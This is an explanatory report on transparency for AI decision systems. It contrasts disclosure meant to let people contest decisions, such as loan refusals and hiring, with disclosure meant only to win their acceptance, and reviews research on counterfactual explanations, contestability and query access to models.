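# Transparency aimed at accountability versus transparency aimed at acceptance

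## Two aims of disclosure: letting people contest and getting them to accept

Banks, courts, employers and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to make decisions about people, or to advise the staff who make them. Transparency means giving out information about such a system, including what it is for, how it works, which data it used and why it produced a particular result. An organisation can have two different reasons for doing this. It may want people to be able to check the system and have a wrong decision changed, or it may want them to feel comfortable with the system and accept it.

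Take a bank whose AI system turns down an application for a loan. The bank might send the applicant this reassuring notice:

> Thank you for applying. Our advanced system weighed many factors to reach a fair and responsible decision. Unfortunately we cannot offer you a loan at this time.

Or it might send her this itemised one:

> We refused your application because your score was 612 and we lend at 640 or above. We calculated the score from this record: income of £2,100 a month, existing debts of £9,400, and two missed payments in the past year. If any of this is wrong, or you think we should have treated it differently, you can write to our review office within 30 days. A reviewer who took no part in the decision will look at your case and can reverse the refusal.

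Suppose the applicant has never missed a payment, and the two missed payments on her file belong to somebody with a similar name. She can spot the mistake in the itemised notice within seconds and knows where to report it, though she has to work out for herself whether she would clear 640 without the missed payments. The reassuring notice gives her nothing to dispute. Everything in it may be true, but the bank could send it unchanged to every applicant it refuses, including those it refuses by mistake.

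### The vocabulary

An organisation discloses information for accountability so that affected people, or someone acting for them, can check a system or decision and have it changed. It discloses information for acceptance so that people feel comfortable with a system or decision and resist it less. To contest a decision is to challenge it as wrong and demand that someone review or reverse it. Recourse, by contrast, is advice on what to change about oneself to get a better decision next time, and it assumes the present decision is correct. For example, the advice "Reduce your debts and apply again" doesn't help a woman who was refused credit because of someone else's missed payments.

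The applicant is a decision subject, a person about whom a system makes or informs a decision. A loan officer who sees the system's recommendation and decides whether to follow it is an advice user. The officer needs to know whether to rely on this recommendation, while the applicant needs to know whether the bank has misjudged her and, if so, what she can do about it. So an explanation that serves one well may be useless to the other.

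In this field, an explanation is an account of why a system produced an output. A common kind, the feature attribution, lists how much each input raised or lowered the output. For a loan application, it might show that missed payments lowered the applicant's score a lot and income raised it a little. LIME and Shapley values are widely used methods for computing feature attributions. Another kind, the counterfactual explanation, states a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision, for example that the bank would have lent if the applicant had no missed payments on record.

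Either kind can be wrong about the system. Weller (2017), in *Challenges for Transparency*, a short survey of the benefits and dangers of openness about algorithms, calls an explanation faithful if it conveys a true understanding and hides no important detail, much like a witness's oath in court. Weller admits that this notion is hard to define. In an example from the survey, an image classifier that tells wolves from huskies may rely on snow in the background. An explanation that highlighted the animal's muzzle would then look sensible to a person but be false. So one can't judge whether an explanation is faithful by whether it matches what a person would find relevant.

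### Accountability needs a forum

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens complained that the word "accountability" had become a dustbin for good intentions, and proposed a narrow definition for judging the institutions of the European Union. He defined accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

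The obligation excludes actors who give whatever account they please. The forum must be a specific person or institution, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. Consequences must be possible, even if nobody ever imposes them; for Bovens, this separates accountability from "non-committal provision of information". Possible consequences include a veto over the decision and public disgrace, as well as fines. The forum need not impose them itself. For example, an ombudsman with no power to punish can expose a fault and leave parliament to apply the pressure.

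Transparency is therefore necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because an organisation can publish information that no forum examines. In the loan case the bank is the actor. The applicant can ask questions and reach a judgement, but she cannot make the bank do anything, so she is at best part of a forum. A court is a forum, and so is the review office if it can really reverse the decision. If the itemised notice left out its last two sentences, she would know that the bank had made a mistake but have nowhere to take her complaint.

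### Who receives an explanation and who gains from it

Weller's survey lists eight types of transparency, sorted by purpose. In the list, "deployer" means the organisation that owns a system and releases it to users.

1. A developer learns how the system is working, in order to debug or improve it.
2. A user gets a sense of what the system does and why, enough to predict its behaviour in unforeseen circumstances and to build some trust in the technology.
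3. Society at large comes to understand the system's strengths and limits and grows comfortable with them, "overcoming a reasonable fear of the unknown".
4. A user learns why the system reached one particular decision, so as to check that it worked properly and to mount a meaningful challenge. The examples are credit approval and criminal sentencing.
5. An expert, perhaps a regulator, audits the trail behind a decision in detail, above all after something like a self-driving car crash, and can assign liability.
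6. Testers monitor the system against safety standards.
7. A user feels comfortable with a prediction or decision and therefore keeps using the system.
8. A user does something that the deployer wants, such as clicking through to buy a product that Amazon has recommended with an explanation attached.

Weller then distinguishes an explanation's audience from its beneficiary. The first six types broadly benefit society if the explanations are faithful. In types 7 and 8, the user is the audience but the deployer is the beneficiary, which makes the motive for explaining suspect.

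Type 4, challenge, and type 7, comfort, deserve a closer look together, because from outside they can be hard to tell apart. Both explain a single decision to a single person. "We declined you because of your payment history" could belong to either. Weller worries that a deployer might soothe its users with an explanation that has nothing in it, and cites a 1978 experiment at a library copying machine in which an empty reason won compliance. There is a subtler danger too, which Weller raises for type 8: a deployer can choose, from a large set of faithful explanations, the one that suits it. The bank could truthfully tell the applicant that she would have got the loan with smaller debts, and never mention the missed payments. (This sits awkwardly with Weller's own definition, on which hiding an important detail makes an explanation unfaithful. But a counterfactual can be perfectly true and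 still steer her away from the error.)

Weller's scheme fits decision subjects better with two adjustments. First, the "user" in type 7 stays with a product, but a refused loan applicant has no product to stay with, so the bank benefits from her comfort because she doesn't complain. Second, whether she benefits too depends on whether the refusal was correct, which is what she would need to find out. Feeling at ease with a correct refusal does her good and spares her a pointless appeal, but feeling at ease with a mistaken one means she loses a loan she should have had. Weller does set a minimum for people whose liberty is at stake. Judges in many American states use COMPAS, a private company's tool that predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend, and Weller holds that the prisoner should have at least type 4.

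### Explanations built to convince

In *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, Herman (2017) makes a related distinction between two strategies developers use to construct explanations. A descriptive strategy matches the underlying model as closely as the explanation's format allows. A persuasive strategy gives up some of that fidelity to suit the reader's preferences, expertise and patience. For instance, a developer might fit a decision tree forty levels deep to imitate a complex model, then cut everything below the tenth level because nobody could follow the rest.

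By this definition, nearly every usable explanation is partly persuasive. Even the itemised loan notice is, because it leaves out the scoring formula. That isn't dishonest, but problems arise when people's approval becomes the measure of quality. People more readily understand and trust explanations that match what they already expected, so a developer who tunes explanations to user ratings will drift towards users' expectations, including the mistaken ones. Publication adds to the drift, because researchers publish the methods that score best and others copy them.

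Herman suggests writing the pull of expectation into the mathematics, where developers can see it. Call the model's output for some case *m*, the output according to the explanation *e*, and the output that the user expected *u*. Let *C*, a number from 0 to 1, be the user's "conviction", meaning how far she trusts her own judgement over the explanation. Herman's extra term penalises the explanation by *C*(*u* − *e*)², summed over cases. Put this beside an ordinary squared-error measure of fidelity, (*m* − *e*)², and a line of algebra gives the best-scoring explanation for a single case:

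*e* = (*m* + *Cu*) / (1 + *C*)

The explanation describes what the model did when *C* is 0, and falls halfway between that and what the user already believed when *C* is 1. A developer who writes the term down can at least choose *C*, while one who simply keeps whichever explanations users like best may be shifting them toward users' beliefs in the same way without knowing by how much. Herman's other proposal is to build the descriptive explanation first and simplify it in a separate step, so that developers can measure what was lost in simplifying.

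### Trust is the wrong thing to maximise

Organisations that want acceptance usually speak of trust, a word that covers both aims. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, credit Dwyer with distinguishing trust enforcement, which presents selected information to instil trust, from trust empowerment, which provides all the relevant information and lets people decide how far to trust. Atf and Lewis pooled 90 studies and found a weak positive correlation, about 0.2, between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. Because their definition of trust includes both enforcement and empowerment, the correlation cannot show whether explanations helped people judge the system or just persuaded them to trust it.

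The idea behind empowerment goes back to Piotr Cofta's work at British Telecom. Dwyer (2011), in *Traces of Digital Trust*, developed it under the name "trust-enablement". In this view, a well-designed digital environment lets people come to trust or distrust on their own terms, and distrust may be the sensible result. Dwyer, Basu and Marsh (2013), in *Reflections on Measuring the Trust Empowerment Potential of a Digital Environment*, applied this idea to testing. They argued that if distrust can be as valid as trust, a rise in trust does not indicate success. They also rejected tests of whether the user had made the "right" choice, since trust is personal, and proposed measuring whether the user's uncertainty had fallen.

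That last step goes wrong for decisions like the loan, where there is a right answer to whether the applicant missed two payments. A reassuring notice can reduce her uncertainty by making her sure that the bank treated her fairly when it did not.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill offers a firmer standard. In her lecture on auditing, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, she distinguished trust, which other people give, from trustworthiness, which they have to judge. Trust benefits the person who gives it only if it is well placed, though misplaced trust can greatly benefit a swindler. People can misplace both trust and mistrust. Investors trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with billions, and parents who mistrusted the MMR vaccine exposed their own and other people's children to measles. In a later talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill called more trust a stupid aim. The sensible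 aim, she argued, is more trust in the trustworthy and less in everyone else, which requires evidence of competence, honesty and reliability that ordinary people can use.

Trust can also rise without honesty. Weller mentions experiments by Levine and Schweitzer in which well-meant lies increased people's trust in the liar.

### Intention, content and effect

So far "aim" has covered what the discloser intends, what the disclosure contains, and how it affects recipients, but these don't always match. A bank might add personal data to its refusal letters to look open and keep customers calm, and then find that applicants use the data to catch its mistakes. Another bank might sincerely want people to contest errors but send them forty pages that they can't understand. O'Neill thinks institutions constantly overrate how much arcane information non-experts can handle. A third bank might send a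 clear, checkable letter that sounds so businesslike that people see no point in checking it.

Each of the three has its own observable test.

| | Question | Sign of accountability | Sign of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | What does the discloser count as success? | Errors found, wrong decisions reversed | Fewer complaints, customers kept, higher trust ratings |
| Content | What could a person who suspects a mistake do with it? | Check the data and the rule, then take the case to someone who can change the decision | Nothing, because it would be equally true of any decision |
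| Effect | Do people respond differently to wrong decisions and right ones? | They challenge the wrong ones more, and get them changed | They accept both alike |

Content is the easiest to examine, since anyone can read a notice. Intention is harder, and what an organisation measures is better evidence of it than its stated principles. Effect matters most to the decision subject and takes the most work to establish, because somebody has to know which decisions were wrong. An experimenter can plant errors, but in real use a low number of appeals might mean that the decisions are good, that people don't know they can appeal, or that they have given up. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues distinguish between trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour. The applicant may think the bank untrustworthy and still not write to the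 review office, so she looks the same as a satisfied customer in the bank's statistics. She may stay silent because writing would take an afternoon and she expects to lose.

### When acceptance is a fair thing to want

Trying to win acceptance is not always manipulation. Refusing something sound can do harm, including to other people, as O'Neill's vaccine example shows. Weller makes a similar point about self-driving cars. If they pass demanding safety tests and accidents are very rare, it may make sense to use them without fully understanding how they work, as people already do with aircraft autopilots. Insisting on complete transparency first could mean more deaths. This is why type 3 belongs on the list of public benefits, and why even a reasonable fear of the unknown can be worth overcoming.

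Governments also openly seek acceptance. According to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Beyond Digital Pessimism*, the European Commission has consistently described trust as a foundation for the uptake of new technology, from the General Data Protection Regulation of 2016 to the AI Act of 2024. The Commission reasons that laws that prevent harm make people more willing to use digital services. There is nothing wrong with seeking acceptance this way, provided the laws do prevent harm.

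People can also have good reason to accept a decision that goes against them if they think the procedure was fair. *Tax authorities' interaction with taxpayers*, a theoretical paper on why people pay their taxes, proposes that authorities gain trust and voluntary cooperation when taxpayers see them as legitimate, and risk losing trust when they are hostile and coercive. It distinguishes reason-based trust from implicit trust, and assumes that legitimate power and reason-based trust strengthen each other. The paper models taxpayers, so it applies to algorithms only by analogy, but the analogy seems fair. An applicant who has checked her record, found it accurate and seen the rule the bank applied may be disappointed and still be right to accept the decision.

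There are also legitimate reasons to withhold some information. Weller points out that people can game a system if they know its every detail, and that publishing the data behind it can expose other people's private lives. These are good arguments against releasing a bank's whole model and its customer files, but much weaker arguments against showing an applicant her own record.

An organisation has earned acceptance, rather than merely produced it, when that acceptance depends on the decision being sound. Suppose the bank had made the wrong decision. If the applicant, or someone acting for her, would probably have found out and been able to get it changed, the bank has earned her acceptance. If she would have accepted the wrong decision anyway, the bank has merely produced her acceptance, even if its actual decision was correct.

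O'Neill's example of earning trust is the shop where she buys her socks. The shop makes itself vulnerable to her by giving refunds without asking questions, so it would lose money if the socks were bad. The bank does something similar when it provides an itemised notice and a review office, because it invites a challenge that it might lose.

This standard doesn't require every applicant to investigate. Most people who rely on a company's accounts never read them, relying instead on an auditor who has. O'Neill argues that audits can give less expert people indirect evidence of who deserves their trust. An applicant who never reads the notice may still be right to accept the decision if an ombudsman or regulator tests the system and can force corrections.

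However, a promise of review can itself reassure people. A line about the right to appeal at the foot of a letter is comforting, but the bank risks nothing by including it if the reviewers confirm whatever the system decided. The sock shop takes a risk because it really does refund the money. A bank takes a similar risk when its reviewers sometimes overturn refusals, and outsiders can look for this in its record of reversals.

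## Conceptual analysis: what a person needs in order to contest a decision

A review office can overturn a refusal only if somebody gives it a reason to think the refusal was wrong. Three papers from 2026 argue that a good explanation of the decision usually doesn't supply that reason, although researchers in explainable AI have often assumed it would. According to the papers, an applicant refused by a bank would usually do better with a copy of the record the bank used and a chance to try out its model.

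### Justification, recourse and contesting

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, the philosophers Huang and Grote (2026) separate three purposes that information about a model can serve. One is justification, which concerns whether an organisation should be using the model at all. The evidence for this covers everyone the model might be used to assess. It includes how accurate the model was on test data, whether it works equally well for different groups, and whether it measures the right thing. A model that uses past health costs as a proxy for health needs, for example, may measure the wrong thing. Experts have to produce this evidence, and other people can expect only an assurance that they have done so.

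Recourse and contesting both start from one decision about one person. Recourse is about her next application, while contesting is about a past decision that may have been wrong. When a rejected job applicant contests, her interests conflict with the employer's, because an error could damage its reputation or lead to a lawsuit. She also has to find the error herself.

A justified model can still be wrong about individuals. In an example from Huang and Grote, a hospital's model predicts that a man named Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. The pattern is sensible because vegan diets tend to be low in iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause excess iron. If the model is 95% accurate, he needs a reason to think he is among the 5% of cases it gets wrong in order to contest the prediction, and evidence of the model's overall accuracy can't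 give him one.

Huang and Grote distinguish two standards for how good a person's reason for contesting a decision must be. A triggering standard requires enough evidence to start a review, while an overturn standard requires enough to reverse the decision. They adopt the triggering standard, under which an explanation can be a fair reason to review the decision even if it is useless as proof.

### The 2017 case for counterfactuals

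The idea that counterfactual explanations help people contest decisions goes back to *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). In its example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because she earned £30,000, and that it would have approved the loan if she had earned £45,000. Ideally, such an explanation names the smallest change that would have reversed the decision, with everything else held constant. It doesn't require the bank to reveal how its model works or the applicant to understand the model.

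Wachter and colleagues wanted these statements to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them how to get a better one next time. They reasoned that a person who knows which outside facts drove the decision has something specific to dispute. They also wrote that building trust was essential to increase "societal acceptance" of algorithmic decisions, so they proposed the same statements for both aims this report separates.

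An invented example shows where the argument goes wrong. A bank's model estimates each applicant's chance of repaying a loan, and the bank lends if the estimate is above 0.60. One applicant owes £900, but a clerk has typed £9,000.

| What goes into the model | Estimated chance of repaying | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Her record as it stands, with a debt of £9,000 | 0.58 | Refuse |
| The same record with income £3,000 higher | 0.61 | Lend |
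| The same record with debt £3,000 lower | 0.61 | Lend |
| Her record with the correct debt of £900 | 0.66 | Lend |

The bank can tell her, "We would have approved you if your income were £3,000 higher." She might work extra shifts for a year, reapply and get the loan with the mistaken zero still in her file. If the bank had instead written "if your debts were £6,000", she would have spotted the mistake at once, because she already owes far less than that. Both statements are true and describe equally small changes in pounds, so whether she discovers the error depends on which one the bank happens to send.

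Huang and Grote discuss a closely parallel case, in which a bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file for a woman named Aisha. They point out that clerical errors are more or less random, so nobody can design a procedure that always picks the counterfactual that exposes such an error. It would be far simpler for the bank to show Aisha its record and ask whether it is right.

Discrimination raises a different difficulty, because one counterfactual will hardly ever help a person both seek recourse and contest a decision. Suppose an employer would have hired Kenji if he had one more year of experience, and would also have hired him if he were white. Only the statement about experience helps him seek recourse, because he can't change his race, but he needs the statement about race to contest the decision. Recourse depends on features that people can change, which excludes most of the features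 an employer shouldn't use. Weller's worry about deployers who choose the explanation that suits them applies here too. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call this practice explanation hacking.

The employer also cannot easily disclose them all. A model might favour white men even if neither race alone nor sex alone affects its decisions, so a thorough check has to cover combinations. Three suspect yes-or-no features give 7 combinations to try, and ten give 1,023.

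Even with the right counterfactual, a person may need other evidence to contest a decision. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, was turned down for low-skilled service jobs after taking personality tests. To build a case, he needed to know that a better test score would have got him an interview. He also had to show that his illness had lowered his score and that it didn't affect his work, which he could support with reports from earlier jobs. Another applicant who received the same explanation but had no such reports could have no case.

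### What makes a decision wrong

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) criticize the 2017 paper for never saying when a challenge based on a counterfactual should succeed. To answer that, they first define what counts as a wrong decision.

Let *y* be 1 if an applicant would in fact repay and 0 if she would not. The normatively correct decision is simply *y*: lend to the people who will pay the money back. "Normative" here refers to the bank's own aim, whether or not that aim is a good one. Since the bank can't see the future, it works from features such as income and debt. Call the applicant's true features *x*, and let *p*(*x*) be the true probability that somebody with those features repays. The bank also chooses a threshold τ (tau), which fixes how much risk it will take. The epistemically correct decision, meaning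 the one that the evidence warrants, is then

*d*(*x*) = 1 if *p*(*x*) > τ, and 0 otherwise,

where 1 means lend and 0 means refuse.

The bank doesn't know *p* or, for certain, *x*. It has a model's estimate, *p̂*, and a record, *x̃*, that may contain mistakes. So what it actually does is

*d̂*(*x̃*) = 1 if *p̂*(*x̃*) > τ, and 0 otherwise.

In the example τ is 0.60 and *p̂*(*x̃*) is 0.58, so the bank refuses. The estimate on her true features, *p̂*(*x*), is 0.66. If the model is sound, the epistemically correct decision was to lend. Nobody can know whether lending was also normatively correct unless she gets the loan.

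A decision can meet one standard and fail the other. Suppose the bank refuses a hundred applicants whose records are accurate and whose true chance of repaying is 0.58. About 58 of them would have repaid. Those 58 refusals are normatively incorrect but epistemically correct, and no one could find a fault in the data or the model behind them.

Freiesleben and colleagues then rank the errors that a person might be able to show, from the strongest ground for reversal to the weakest.

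| Level | What is wrong | What can help to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision misjudges whether she would repay | Overruling evidence that the model ignored |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision misjudges what her features warrant | Wrong feature values; equally good models that disagree |
| Somewhere contestability | The decision is wrong for her or for someone very like her | Counterfactuals; Anchors |
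| Somewhere inaccuracy | The estimate is off for her or for someone very like her | LIME |

The scheme binds the bank to its own principles, which is useful in a negotiation, but it doesn't cover complaints about the principles themselves. An applicant who thinks the bank should take more risk, or should ignore her postcode, has to argue on ethical grounds, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set aside. Kenji's complaint about race is largely of this kind.

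### Why explanations find errors only nearby

An explanation cannot reveal an error by itself. The reader has to compare it with some idea of how a sensible lender would behave. Freiesleben and colleagues give a striking case from a standard set of 1,000 German credit records. They trained a decision tree and found a rejected applicant who had asked for 1,344 and would have been approved had he asked for 1,382. LIME agreed that asking for more money raised his score. (They had let the tree grow without limit, and it was right 68% of the time on data where approving everybody would have been right 70% of the time.)

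The apparent absurdity of that doesn't show that the applicant should get the loan, even if the reader's sense of how lending works is correct. The argument differs slightly for each method.

The counterfactual describes an imaginary near-twin of the applicant whom the bank would approve. If two people this similar ought to receive the same decision, one of the decisions must be wrong, but it might be the twin's. Freiesleben and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up world in which people differ in a single feature, *x*, between 0 and 1. The true chance of repaying equals *x*, and the bank should lend above 0.5. Its faulty model estimates 2*x* for people below 0.5 and 2 − 2*x* for the rest, so the bank lends to people between 0.25 and 0.75. An applicant at 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40 and is correctly refused. Her twin at 0.26 gets 0.52 and is wrongly given a loan. The applicant has found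 a real error, but it gives her no grounds for overturning her own refusal.

LIME gets its feature attributions by fitting a straight line to the model's estimates for cases close to the applicant. For somebody at 0.60 in the same made-up world, the line slopes downwards: a higher *x* lowers the estimate, although it really raises the chance of repaying. So the estimates must be wrong around there, and they are. At 0.55 the model gives 0.90. Yet everybody between 0.50 and 0.70 deserves a loan and gets one. The estimates are wrong and all the decisions are right. (This applicant was approved, but swapping the labels gives the same result for a refusal.)

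The Anchors method looks for a set of conditions under which the model's decision nearly always stays the same. Here the anchor is "between 0.25 and 0.75, lend", which conflicts with a correct rule, "below 0.5, refuse", for everyone between 0.25 and 0.5. The anchor also covers someone at 0.55, but the rule does not, and her approval is fine. The theorem that Freiesleben and colleagues state for this method is about a person whom the correct rule does cover, and they concede too little about her case. If a correct rule requires the opposite decision for her, then the decision is wrong. But she could have shown that from the rule and the decision alone, so the anchor still adds nothing to her case.

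People's ideas about sensible lending can also be mistaken. A lender may rightly treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, and a very high income can go with volatile self-employment.

These arguments are convincing against the overturn standard but weaker against the triggering standard. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that a nearby error can be a starting point, though a weak one because most models have errors somewhere. Still, a reviewer who learns that an applicant would have got the loan by asking for 38 more has good reason to open the file.

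### Three kinds of evidence that bear on the decision itself

The clearest ground for contesting a decision is that it used wrong feature values. Suppose the applicant produces a statement showing that she owes £900, and the bank enters that figure into its own model and gets 0.66. To keep refusing her, the bank would have to argue that its own model can't be trusted. To make this challenge, she needs to see the values on file. She also needs to know what score the correct values would produce, because otherwise the bank could accept her correction and reply that it makes no difference. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore recommend "what-if" access, which lets a person try a limited number of alternative inputs.

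Another kind of evidence comes from disagreement among equally accurate models. Building a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used to start training. A bank could repeat the process with different choices and get models that are just as accurate overall but decide some cases differently. Suppose it trains 100 models, and 70 refuse the applicant while 30 approve her. If she should have the loan, 70% of the models are wrong about her, and if she shouldn't, 30% are. Either way, a model drawn at random had at least a 30% chance of misjudging her. In general, the smaller share is a lower limit on the chance that a randomly drawn model is wrong about the applicant.

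Freiesleben and colleagues count such disagreement among the evidence that can warrant reversal, which seems too strong. The smaller of two shares can never exceed one half, so disagreement alone can't show that a refusal was more likely wrong than right. But it does mean the refusal depended partly on chance, which is a good reason to have a person review the case.

The last kind is overruling evidence, which consists of relevant facts that the model did not use. If software flags a student for cheating, she might produce her handwritten notes and the version history of her essay. The model may have processed its inputs correctly even though she is innocent. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle of total evidence, under which beliefs should rest on everything one knows. They also prove that if a lender makes the best possible use of its information,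 extra features can never increase the expected number of wrong decisions.

That proof is about averages and assumes the extra information is available for everyone. In real disputes, people submit the facts that help them and withhold the rest. Usually no model can process the new facts either, so the student has to argue that they are relevant and somebody has to judge her argument. Some errors can't be corrected with any evidence available today, as with an applicant who looks certain to default but will win the lottery next year.

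### Five places where a challenge can fail

Good evidence gets nowhere unless somebody has to act on it, as Bovens's definition of accountability implies. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, lists five points at which a challenge can break down. Applied to the loan, they are:

1. **Opacity.** The bank refuses the applicant and gives no reason.
2. **Explanation without evidence.** It cites her high debts, but she can't check the figure or compare herself with similar applicants.
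3. **Evidence without a forum.** She can prove that she owes £900 and has nowhere to send the proof.
4. **A forum without standards.** The bank has an appeals desk, but nobody has laid down what counts as a successful appeal, so the staff can decide as they like.
5. **Standards without remedies.** The bank agrees that the figure was wrong and changes nothing.

Stewart, who also coded 168 legal cases, argues that research and regulation have concentrated on opacity and neglected the other four. A bank can explain a refusal very well and still leave the applicant stuck at the second point, where she understands the decision but can do nothing about it.

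Stewart's pipeline, in which each of the five stages requires the one before, is too strict. Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) note in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* that an applicant can object to a refusal without knowing the reason for it. Similarly, the student with her version history doesn't need to know how the cheating software works. But a gap near the end of the list makes a challenge fail whatever comes before it. For example, an applicant with perfect evidence gains nothing if the bank won't correct its decisions.

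### Letting people question the model

Huang and Grote would let people test their own counterfactuals on the model a limited number of times. Behm could then ask what would have happened if he had a better personality score or were of a different race. If the employer chose the counterfactual, it might tell him that he would have got the job with a PhD, which may be true but would not help him contest the decision.

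Stewart develops a similar proposal, "counterfactual interrogation", in much more detail. After an adverse decision, a person would have 30 days to ask for access. She could submit up to 50 altered versions of her application and receive a score, a margin of uncertainty and a percentile rank for each, but no information about the model's internals. The organisation would have to use the same version of the model that judged her. If it had failed to keep that version, the presumption would go in her favour.

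Stewart's worked example is Maria, a 58-year-old engineer whose application scores 0.42 when the employer requires 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71. When she instead changes her name to "Michael Gordon", it rises to 0.58. Results like these would give her grounds for an appeal, and the employer would have to justify the difference. Any change that turns a rejection into an acceptance would qualify, as would a shift of more than 15 percentile points. Stewart admits that these cut-offs are provisional. They rest partly on informal tests in which equivalent wordings moved scores by 2 to 5 points.

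Some of Maria's tests are weaker evidence than others. She also replaces two older software technologies on her CV with two newer ones, and the score rises to 0.69, but an employer could fairly answer that these are different skills. Stewart accepts that people will dispute which changes ought to make no difference and leaves that to whoever hears the appeal. Maria can therefore use the queries to question the employer, but someone with authority still has to judge the employer's answer.

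A single query might be enough for the loan applicant. If she enters her true details and gets 0.66 where the bank got 0.58, she knows that the bank's record must differ from the facts somewhere, even if she never sees it.

Leofante and colleagues at Imperial College London want a system that can respond to objections with its own arguments. They think contesting a decision requires an explanation, grounds for objecting, a way for both sides to interact, and the ability to correct any fault the objection exposes. They imagine a bank with three rules: an employed person with no career breaks counts as continuously employed, the bank lends to people who are continuously employed, and it refuses everyone else. A feature attribution might show an applicant who has taken parental leave that career breaks lowered her chances. If she sees the rules, she can object more specifically that the bank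 treats parental leave as an interruption of employment. The bank could then add an exception.

The technique they recommend, computational argumentation, represents a dispute as a network of arguments that attack or support one another, and uses formal methods to work out which ones survive. One argument might be "Refuse her, because her employment was not continuous." The argument "The break was parental leave" attacks it. The bank might attack that in turn by saying that she has no proof, and she could defeat the bank's reply with a letter from her employer. If the bank has no further reply, the argument for refusal is defeated.

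Unlike a single letter, such an exchange allows follow-up questions. But in 2024 Leofante and colleagues described it as a research programme, because although others had built many of the parts, joining them into a working system would take considerable engineering. Also, when the underlying model is a neural network, the arguments in the exchange are a simplified picture of it. If that picture isn't faithful, the applicant may win a debate about reasons that had nothing to do with her refusal.

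### Whether ordinary people could use any of this

Yaojun can use his explanation only if he knows something about diet, iron and thalassemia, and Huang and Grote admit that this is a lot to expect. They compare him to a patient who sees a doctor about a headache and knows everything about his own life, but can't tell which part of it is causing the pain. Similarly, Behm may not have realised that his disorder was relevant to a personality test.

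They propose providing case workers, an idea from the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh. A case worker who knew the model and had seen earlier disputes could suggest what to ask. Stewart also proposes that the organisation run a standard set of tests on request and report the results in plain language, with publicly funded help for harder cases. There is a precedent in American fair housing enforcement, where trained testers, rather than people looking for homes, submit paired applications that differ only in a trait such as race.

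Professional help costs money, and Stewart concedes that a right to test means little to people who can't get that help. But some types of error are much easier to contest than others. Proving discrimination may take a lawyer and a statistician, while a woman who owes £900 needs no training to see that a figure of £9,000 is wrong, provided someone shows it to her.

### Whether it holds machines to a double standard

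Zerilli and colleagues (2019) argued that people who demand explanations from AI hold it to a higher standard than human decision-makers, whose bias and motivated reasoning make them at least as opaque. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, go further and argue that in most cases there is no right to an explanation of an automated decision, because it would be unnecessary, impossible to provide or worse than other ways of getting what people want from it. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable scientific and social policies. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a general right.

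Stewart offers three reasons for treating algorithms differently than human decision-makers: algorithms repeat the same decision across thousands of cases, nobody can cross-examine them, and their exact scores make exact tests possible. The point about cross-examination is weaker than it looks, since Zerilli and colleagues would say that a loan officer's answers under questioning may be rationalisations. Exact scores make testing easy, but that doesn't show that anyone is owed a test. Repetition is the best reason, because a faulty model can make the same mistake at every branch, while a prejudiced loan officer harms the people who come to one desk.

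Perhaps a better reply is that a person needs much besides an explanation, such as a copy of her record and the chance to correct it and add evidence. She could reasonably demand these from a human loan officer too, so asking a bank for them creates no double standard. The complaint is a reasonable objection to repeated queries, because employers don't let a rejected candidate repeat an interview 50 times with small changes.

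Karlan and Kugelberg may be right that such cases are rare, but the number of known cases is poor evidence for it. A bad decision that only an explanation would have exposed goes uncounted if nobody gives one. Critics of a right to explanation have proposed that independent bodies test models, as regulators test medicines. Huang and Grote reply that this leaves the individual with no role. Such testing would also do little for Yaojun, whose hospital's model had already passed its tests.

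### Whether people would game the system

A person who can query a model can also learn how to get a favorable output from it. Huang and Grote take this risk seriously, partly because people who are already well off can better exploit what they learn. Enough queries might also let someone reconstruct the model or infer private facts about the people in its data. Both query proposals include a limit for these reasons.

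Stewart calculates that 50 queries would cover less than 1% of the possibilities in a typical system, and points out that fair housing tests have run since 1968 without the predicted abuse. The calculation is a better argument against the worry that people will copy the model than against the worry that they will game it, because an applicant needs to find only one easy change that works. She could locate the cut-off on a £50,000 income scale to within £100 in nine queries by repeatedly halving the range.

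How much gaming matters depends on whether people can change the input without changing the fact behind it. Maria could reword her CV in an afternoon. But if the bank takes debts from credit records, an applicant can game that input by paying off the debt, which is what the bank wants. Correcting a false entry isn't gaming either. For fraud detection, where the person asking may be a fraudster, Stewart would allow access only through licensed representatives.

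Organisations have an incentive to cheat too. A company could recognise the standard test queries and suppress the differences they were meant to reveal, while treating real applicants as before. Stewart compares this to cheating on car emissions tests, and proposes unannounced checks with unfamiliar queries, as well as penalties for companies that process tests differently from real applications.

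## Experiments on whether explanations persuade

An explanation may change how a refused loan applicant feels about the refusal even if it gives her nothing to dispute. Researchers have studied such effects in experiments since the 1970s. Most participants were deciding whether to take advice or do a stranger a favour, so applying the results to someone who was refused a loan takes some care.

### Research that set out to win acceptance

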